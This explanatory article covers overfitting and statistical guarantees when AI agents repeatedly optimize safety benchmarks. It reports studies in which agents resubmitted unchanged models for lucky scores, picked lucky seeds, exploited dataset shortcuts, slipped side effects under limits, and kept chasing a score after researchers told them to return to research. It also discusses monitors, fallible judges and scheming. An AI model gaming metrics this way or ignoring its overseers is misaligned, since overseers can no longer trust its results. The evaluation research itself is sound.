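Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each kind of misbehaviour for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods and tried each one on a small open model for about half an hour. An evaluator then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks and calculated, for each, what fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method had to improve the score on every benchmark to get above zero. The agents knew which benchmarks they were optimizing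 but never saw the test items.

The agents tried between 44 and 221 methods for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of the distance closed by the best method ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success). For deception, the best method closed 82%, and Anthropic reports an average of 85% over several runs.

These scores are somewhat too high, as Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge, because each is the best of many noisy results. On a single 200-item benchmark, a score near 50% has a standard deviation of 3.5 points, and the best of 150 equally good methods would score about nine points too high on average. Averaging over four independent benchmarks would halve that excess. An excess of that size can't explain most of the improvement in deception, but it could easily determine which of several good methods ranks first.

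The researchers kept one more benchmark hidden for each kind of misbehaviour, which tested the same failure in a different setting, such as a new dataset or type of task. In all ten cases, the method that ranked first on the optimized benchmarks beat the untrained model on the hidden one. The researchers then chose whichever leading method had the best hidden score for further tests. Its gain on the hidden benchmark held up on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

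Because the hidden benchmark had influenced the choice of methods, they used a separate test called Petri. In a Petri audit, one language model invents scenarios and talks to the model under test, and a judge rates the worst behaviour on a scale from 1 to 10. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model in almost every comparison.

These tests show that the agents found methods with real effects. They don't measure the overfitting gap, because the hidden benchmarks differ from the optimized ones in content and difficulty. Measuring it would require a second set of items from the same benchmarks, as in Bertran and colleagues' design.

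For two kinds of misbehaviour, Chen, Wen and Kirchner also audited methods from lower down the ranking. Lower audit scores are better.

| Method's position on the optimized benchmarks | Deception audit | Prompt-injection audit |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the median | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

A method in the middle of the ranking was about as safe under audit as the winner. Overfitting could explain this if the top methods differed from the middle ones mainly in luck or in fitting details of the benchmarks. But the small models may also have reached the limit of what they can learn in half an hour of training. Four methods for each of two failures are too few to tell which explanation is right.

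### What happens with only one benchmark

An appendix to the same study reports experiments in which agents had just one benchmark to optimize. For prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing, the winning method closed 71% of the distance on the benchmark it was optimized for. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed 2% on one and −12% on the other, where the trained model did worse than the untrained one. On a fourth benchmark, which tests models that use software tools, it closed 69%. Much of the improvement therefore carried over to one of the three other benchmarks, but nobody could have predicted which one from the optimized score.

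A larger experiment on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals, gave a clearer result. Three teams of eight agents each optimized a different benchmark, and together they trained and scored 453 methods. The median agent's best method closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the distance on the three benchmarks. The researchers then tested each team's winner on three benchmarks the team had not optimized. Each time, one score rose and two fell, and the average change was at most three percentage points in either direction.

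The gains are too large to be explained by sampling noise on 200 items, so the winners would probably also do well on new items from the benchmark they had optimized. The agents had fitted the benchmark's particular kind of jailbreak. An analyst can similarly fit a generator's templates without showing any overfitting gap on generated items. More items of the same kind would not have prevented this. The main experiments used several benchmarks to prevent it, but three to five is still a very small sample of the ways a model can misbehave.

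### Side effects within the permitted margin

A search can also exploit the limits meant to prevent side effects. In the main experiments, Chen, Wen and Kirchner rejected a method if its confidence interval on any of three tests of general ability lay entirely below the untrained model's. With 200 to 300 items per test, this rule catches only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods passed, but all ten lowered accuracy at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

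The same thing happened with refusals. For a week, twelve agents trained a 32-billion-parameter model to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. Refusing more requests is the easiest way to do this, so the researchers rejected models that refused harmless requests significantly more often than the untrained one. To pass, a model's confidence interval on the judge's scale had to start at or below 1.024. The best accepted model's interval started at exactly that limit, and its average score was 1.047, compared with 1.011 for the untrained model. In a similar run on a 72-billion-parameter model, the winner passed by 0.001.

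When hundreds of submissions are close to the limit on side effects and the test measures those effects noisily, the best accepted submission is likely to be one whose side effects the test underestimated by chance. This is the winner's curse again, applied to the constraint instead of the score. Measuring the side effects again on new items would correct for it.

In these larger runs the agents optimized the Petri audit itself, so it was no longer a separate test. This was also true when Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5's best method closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, while the released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, had closed 72%. The real difference between the two versions of Opus 4.8 may be larger, because the 65% is the best of many attempts at the same audit.

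### Resubmitting in the hope of luck

Anthropic's monitor checked the records of all 1,601 methods from the main experiments and flagged 39 for cheating. In 26 cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in case random variation in the scoring raised its score. One of these reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none became a reported result. Agents in Anthropic's studies also broke rules in other ways that have more to do with security and supervision than with the statistics of reused test sets.

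The low rate of 2.4% depends on how well the monitor recognises cheating, and the agents often described their intentions openly in their reasoning. Chen, Wen and Kirchner note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. Even an honest agent can produce the same inflation by making a trivial change to a model and resubmitting it, and a monitor would have trouble distinguishing this from research.

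Arcadia Impact, a research organisation, saw similar behaviour in runs of about 16 hours. In each run, four to six Claude agents together made a couple of hundred submissions. In one run, the agents had to teach a model new concepts. Every submission received a score on a supposedly held-out metric, which also appeared on a leaderboard. One agent decided that the public metric was uninformative and optimized the held-out one directly. Another concluded that the held-out metric was mostly noise and made more than ten near-identical submissions in a row.

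Noise was a bigger problem when the agents had to write a blog post for a language model to grade. After about 150 submissions the text had hardly changed, because the agents kept resubmitting it to get a lucky grade. Arcadia's researchers told them to return to the research, but the agents kept following the original instruction to maximise the score. A second attempt with a different Claude model had much the same result.

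In the most successful run, the agents had to give a model a hidden behaviour that would survive further training. They reached the maximum score almost immediately, so the metric was no longer useful. They then devised harder tests and improved their methods on those. A repeat of the run had a similar outcome. This is only one task, but it suggests that a noisy score can be worse than one the agents can no longer improve.

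### A high score that did not transfer

Anthropic's earlier study (Wen et al., April 2026) shows how far a score can rise when agents query one test set freely. The agents had to train a strong model using labels from a much weaker one. A score of 0 meant the strong model was no better than the weak one, and a score of 1 meant it was as good as if it had trained on the correct labels.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents working in parallel reached 0.97 in five days. The agents had no access to the labels, but they were optimizing this score, so the 0.97 is not an independent estimate. Still, a rise from 0.23 is hard to attribute to luck alone.

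The researchers tried two of the agents' ideas on new datasets, allowing changes only to the settings. Both worked on mathematics, but only the best idea worked on coding. The researchers then tried one of the leading ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. That idea had scored 0.78 on the original task, but the improvement here was half a point, which is within the noise.

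Overfitting is only one possible reason for this failure. The idea relied on the strong model's preferences between two answers, which were too weak in the production data to correct the teacher's mistakes. Wen and colleagues suspect they measured these preferences badly, since they tried only one way of asking for them. They also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular dataset and models. That is closer to what happened with the single safety benchmarks than to fitting noise in a test set.

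Some of those features were shortcuts. On the mathematics data, agents noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct. On the coding data, they worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models were more often right. Neither shortcut needs the weak teacher, so a high score would not help answer the research question. A fresh sample of test items would contain the same shortcuts and give the same high score.

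The agents also selected lucky random seeds. According to Wen and colleagues, only very strict limits on submissions stopped this, such as ten submissions in hundreds of hours of research. With looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and still selected lucky seeds. This is partly because the expected best score falls slowly as the number of submissions falls. If equally good models have independent, normally distributed scores, the best of 1,000 is on average 3.2 standard deviations above their shared mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above and the best of 10 is still 1.5 above.

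### Hundreds of queries and thousands

No agent in these experiments queried one test set anywhere near thousands of times. The table shows how much the majority-vote attack would gain on two of the test sets, assuming that the analyst sees exact scores, each item is scored as either right or wrong, and accuracy starts at 50%.

| Test set | Queries in the experiment | Gain from the attack | Gain after 5,000 queries |
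|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment task, 20,000 items | about 300 | 4 points | 16 points |
| One safety benchmark, 200 items | about 160 | 26 points | 50 points |

On the sentiment task, a few hundred scores could not have caused much overfitting even if the agent had tried to overfit, so the small gap there is weak evidence of what would happen after 5,000 queries. On the safety benchmarks, 160 scores would have been enough for a large gain, but the agents had to submit a single small model after half an hour of training, and building a vote of many earlier models into it would have been difficult. That restriction and a monitor that read the code may have protected the benchmarks as much as the agents' good behaviour did.

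A larger collection of research tasks also has hidden test data, but its agents make few attempts. Lu, Konan and Liu (2026), in *Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists*, turned 1,000 published papers into tasks in which an agent tries to improve on the paper's method. An agent can test freely on one part of the data while another part stays hidden. In trials on ten of these tasks, agents beat the original method in 84% of attempts when they started from its code and in 74% when they started from scratch. Each attempt involved about 25 experiments on average. The leaderboard averages the visible and hidden scores, so a gain on the visible part alone would still count for half.

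The agents in all these experiments were general-purpose models, and nobody had trained them to raise a score on a reused test set. Lu and colleagues trained a small model to propose research ideas. It first learned to imitate ideas from earlier attempts, then received rewards based on the measured results of 1,500 ideas. On ten papers kept out of training, the median score of its ideas rose from 41 to 84 after the first stage and to 106 after the second, on a scale where 0 matches the paper's own method. The rewards seem to have taught it something that carried over to new problems. But the small model only suggested ideas, and a separate model carried them out under fixed conditions, so the small model had no chance to learn which submissions would reveal the most about a test set.

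## What can be guaranteed when an agent queries a safety metric thousands of times?

Suppose a developer asks an AI agent to make a chat model safer. The safety metric is the share of test prompts on which the model gives an unsafe answer. A judge, usually another language model, decides which answers are unsafe. The agent submits 5,000 versions of the model one at a time and learns only whether each one beats the best so far. The developer decides in advance to stop the run after ten improvements.

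This is the one-bit Ladder, so the bound that Bertran and colleagues proved applies. At the tenth improvement there are at most about 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> possible transcripts. Dividing the 5% chance of failure equally among the ten improvements gives a margin of

$$\alpha = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\!\left(\frac{2}{0.005}\binom{4999}{9}\right)} \approx \sqrt{\frac{34.9}{n}}$$

With 500 prompts, the margin is 26 percentage points, compared with 6 points for a model that the developer tests once. A version that gives unsafe answers to 10% of the test prompts could therefore give them to as many as 36% of prompts in the full population. With 50,000 prompts the margin is 2.6 points, and a two-point margin requires about 87,000 prompts.

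This search multiplies the number of prompts needed for a given margin by 19, whatever the size of the test set. After the search, 500 prompts give about the same margin as 27 unused prompts.

### When no prompt produces a failure

Developers often want to know whether a model that never failed in testing is safe enough to release. Hoeffding's inequality gives a looser bound than necessary for such a model. A model with failure rate p passes all n independent prompts with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. In a single test of 500 prompts, this probability is about 5% when p is 0.6%. Passing all 500 therefore bounds the failure rate at 0.6% with 95% confidence.

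After the search, the same calculation has to cover every transcript that could have led to the tenth improvement:

$$\binom{4999}{9}(1-p)^n \le 0.005 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 1-e^{-69.1/n}$$

For 500 prompts the bound is now 13%. (If the first clean result comes at an earlier improvement, the bound is lower, for example 4.2% at the third.)

| Test prompts | Margin after one use | Margin after the search | Failure-rate bound, no failures, one use | Failure-rate bound, no failures, after the search |
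|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 27 points | No guarantee | 11% | 94% |
| 200 | 10 points | 42 points | 1.5% | 29% |
| 500 | 6 points | 26 points | 0.6% | 13% |
| 50,000 | 0.6 points | 2.6 points | 0.006% | 0.14% |

Luck alone can produce part of this increase. If 5,000 versions each fail on 1% of prompts and their errors are independent, about 33 of them will pass all 500. For 5,000 versions fixed in advance, the bound would be 2.3%. The rest of the increase to 13% allows for an agent that uses the answers in the worst possible way, so the true rate may well be much lower.

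A result of zero failures also ends the useful feedback. No later version can beat it, so the agent gets "no" every time and can't tell a failure rate of 0.5% from one of 0.001%.

### Why safety test sets are weaker than they look

Safety benchmarks tend to be small because people have to write or check the prompts. In Anthropic's experiments with automated researchers, Chen and colleagues accepted benchmarks with as few as 25 scorable items. Even if each query returned only one bit, 5,000 queries to a set that small would leave no useful guarantee.

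The prompts are also often variations on a few known attacks. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, grouped similar prompts in four sets of attacks and found that the usual methods overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. At a factor of 5.6, 500 prompts are equivalent to about 89 independent ones. If a model passes or fails each group as a whole, a result with no failures on 89 equal groups bounds the failure rate at 3.3% after one use and 54% after the search.

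Repeating the same prompts under many conditions has a similar effect. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, collected 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. Because of the repetition, these were equivalent to only about 1,716 independent responses, so the published intervals were 2.3 times too narrow.

Rare failures are the hardest case. Kaur considers two models with harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. On the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests, the first would produce a clean result 59% of the time and the second 77%, so a clean result hardly distinguishes them. A model in wide use can still do harm at much lower rates. To bound the failure rate at one in a million, a developer needs clean results on about 3 million prompts for a single test and 69 million after the search.

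Testing each prompt once can also miss occasional failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but 74% of them produced at least one harmful answer when 10,000 answers per request were sampled at random.

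Their method for estimating such probabilities more cheaply is importance sampling. It works as follows.

1. Shift the model's internal activations to make a version that gives harmful answers more often.
2. Sample answers from that version and have a judge mark the harmful ones.
3. Weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one, then average over all the samples.

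The method took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct testing. Estimating probabilities of about one in 10,000 took only 500 samples per request. But the method requires access to the model's weights, and it improves the estimate for each prompt without covering more prompts. In the same experiments, harmless-looking rewrites of a request could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude.

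Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, search over prompts instead, without needing the weights. They start with random prompts, keep the fraction with the most severe results, generate variations that are at least as severe, and repeat. If they keep a tenth each time, three steps reach events with a probability of one in a thousand. They estimated the probability of extremely long answers with as few as 200 evaluations. But the prompts come from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary, and the estimates varied greatly with the choice of that model. Eshra and colleagues therefore warn against reading the estimates as failure rates in deployment.

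Both methods estimate a rate for a model chosen in advance. If an agent optimizes the estimate over thousands of versions, the estimate needs the same correction for reuse as any other score.

### What the calculation assumes

The 26-point margin assumes that the test prompts are independent and that the agent learns about them only through the 5,000 bits. Similar prompts break the first assumption, as just described.

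Many safety benchmarks are public, so an agent may already know the prompts from training. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that memorised test data would bypass their bound, and that small gaps between validation and held-out scores don't fully rule out memorisation. They propose using data collected after the agent's training ended. Error messages and detailed logs can also leak information, as can a shared forum that publishes exact scores, because agents then receive far more than one bit per submission.

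Parallel agents count as one analyst if they can read one another's results. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, five agents shared a forum and a leaderboard and could extend one another's code. Suppose five such agents take turns submitting 1,000 versions each, and each has its own one-bit Ladder with ten improvements. The correct margin for 500 prompts is about 50 points, because the agents can combine everything they learn. Analysing each agent separately would give a margin of only 24 points. If all five shared one Ladder with ten improvements in total, the margin would fall to 26 points.

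The scorer also has to stay fixed, although some random variation is harmless. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B received the same verdict as the majority of 20 answers on only 92.5% of prompts. The bound still holds if this variation is independent from prompt to prompt, but it then covers the average chance of an unsafe answer, not the share of prompts that the model usually handles safely. The bound fails if a fault affects all the prompts together, such as a crash that makes the judge pass everything. If a company updates the judge halfway through the run, each record's margin applies only to the version of the judge that scored it.

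### Flaws that fresh prompts do not reveal

Even if all these assumptions hold, the bound applies to the failure rate the judge reports, which can differ from the true rate. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 5% of prompts and the judge detects only a fifth of them. The measured rate is 1%, and it will also be about 1% on 50,000 new prompts because the judge misses the same share of unsafe answers there. The population score contains the same error, so the overfitting gap is zero. Adding noise, giving less feedback or using new prompts can only make the estimate of that 1% more reliable.

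Asking the same judge again helps very little. According to *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of an item by one language model are equivalent to only one to two independent ratings. For the most consistent model, going from ten ratings to twenty raised the effective number of independent ratings from 1.116 to 1.123.

The agent's search can make the judge less reliable. It favors versions for which the judge reports fewer failures, either because the model is safer or because the judge misses the kind of failures it makes. A judge that catches 80% of the original model's failures may therefore catch far fewer of the final model's, so the developer has to measure the judge's reliability again on the final model. For example, experts can check a random sample of the answers that the judge passed. If they find no unsafe answers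 among 500, at most 0.6% of the passed answers are unsafe, with 95% confidence, provided that the experts are right.

### What different evaluation designs guarantee

The table compares several designs that use 500 prompts at a time, all at 95% confidence. It assumes independent prompts and a fixed judge.

| Design | Margin | Bound after no failures | Versions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact scores, 5,000 queries | None | None | None |
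| Exact scores, 11 queries | 26 points | 12% | The last one |
| One bit, 5,000 queries, ten improvements | 26 points | 13% | Every record |
| One bit, 5,000 queries, three improvements | 15 points | 4% | Every record |
| 500 new prompts for each of 5,000 queries | 11 points | 2.3% | All 5,000 |
| Untouched final set, used once | 6 points | 0.6% | The final one |

A query budget alone does little to reduce the margin unless it is very strict. With exact scores, the margin reaches 26 points by the 11th query. With one-bit feedback, reducing the queries from 5,000 to 500 lowers the margin only from 26 points to 22. Reducing the improvements from ten to three lowers it from 26 to 15.

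An untouched final set gives the best guarantee for the fewest prompts. If a developer lets the agent search on all 1,000 of its prompts, the margin is 19 points. If it keeps 500 of them for a single final test, the margin for the chosen model is 6 points. This guarantee holds however many agents took part and whatever they told one another, as long as nobody used the final prompts to train or choose the model. The agent may find a slightly worse model with the smaller search set, but the developer will know more accurately how good that model is.

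A problem arises if the model fails the final test and the developer wants to try again. If the developer reveals only "pass" or "fail" and stops at the first pass, the only possible transcript before each attempt is a series of fails. Allowing up to ten attempts therefore raises the bound after a clean result from 0.6% to only 1.1%. Revealing which prompts failed would be far more damaging, since the agent could train on them.

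Using new prompts for every query protects all 5,000 scores and gives the agent better guidance. This requires 2.5 million prompts, though no more model runs than testing every version on the same 500. A generator can supply the prompts, but the guarantee then covers only the kinds of prompt it produces.

None of these designs corrects a metric that measures the wrong thing, so the developer also needs a final audit with different prompts, a different format and preferably a different judge. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes one possible method. The developer takes anonymised conversations from an earlier deployment, has the new model write the next reply in each, and checks the replies for misbehaviour. Because the conversations come from real use, they should resemble the model's use after release more closely than a curated benchmark does.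 The method is hardest to apply when the model uses tools, since the developer may have to reconstruct the state of outside systems. Eshra and colleagues point out that, like other direct sampling, it becomes less precise when failures are very rare.

Actively searching for a model's failures can provide more evidence per trial. Kaur gives the example of an attack procedure that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. When the question is whether the harm rate is 0.1% or 0.05%, one failed attack is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 ordinary prompts with no harmful result. If the procedure succeeded against 85% of safe models instead of 10%, five failed attacks would provide less evidence than that single one. To judge an audit, the developer therefore has to test it on models already known to be safe, as well as measure its success rate against unsafe ones.

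### When the evidence shares its errors

Developers usually combine several audits and experiments before releasing a model, and AI agents may do much of that work. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that the combined result could be badly wrong even if every agent is honest. They consider a plan in which each generation of agents helps estimate the probability that the next is scheming, meaning that it is pursuing a hidden goal.

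The argument starts from the fact that nobody can safely deploy a powerful model and wait to see whether it does serious harm. Researchers must instead use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these reveal about the model they care about. Human judgement on such questions can be systematically wrong. When it is, training agents to satisfy human reviewers favours the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice. The same process selects the failures an AI judge overlooks.

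Correct studies can also lead to a wrong conclusion together. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence against scheming but share an assumption about how models behave. For illustration, suppose the odds of scheming start at one to one and each paper halves them. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1%. But suppose there is still a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case none of the papers provides any evidence. The probability is then about 5%, 50 times higher, and ten more papers with the same assumption would hardly change it.

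Human research has this problem too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect it to be worse with agents, for several reasons:

- Agents may share weights and training data, so they tend to make the same mistakes.
- Their mistakes may look unlike human ones, which makes them harder for reviewers to recognise.
- They can produce so much research that reviewers have little time for each result.
- Some of their arguments may eventually be too difficult for people to follow.

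An agent could select a few key papers for people to study closely, but the developer would then have to trust the agent's selection. In other fields, researchers correct errors over time as later experiments contradict earlier ones. Bowkis and colleagues argue that in alignment, the correction might come only after the developer has deployed a dangerous model.

This argument is mainly conceptual, and Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how much more correlated agents' errors are than people's. But Chen and colleagues' main experiments illustrate the concern. Claude models did the research, checked the code for cheating, played the auditor and judged the audits. This makes a shared blind spot more likely than if unrelated systems had done the checking, though it doesn't prove there was one.

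Chen and colleagues reply that starting with measurable failures is comparatively safe. When an agent tries to reduce deception on a benchmark, success is measured by the score, which a persuasive but mistaken argument can't raise. The reply is sound within limits, because a developer can test such a claim on an untouched test set and calculate a margin of error, which isn't possible for a general argument that a model is trustworthy.

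People still have to choose the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand before accepting each benchmark. If a random sample of 25 contains no errors, the error rate could still be as high as 11% at 95% confidence. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their benchmarks are proxies for misbehaviour in deployment, and that agents have nothing to optimize when a failure is unknown or too rare to have a benchmark.

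Developers can check their predictions about common failures that do limited harm after release. The deployment simulation described above makes this straightforward because it produces an expected rate of misbehaviour to compare with the rate users encounter. That comparison would come too late for a failure that would be catastrophic the first time it happened.
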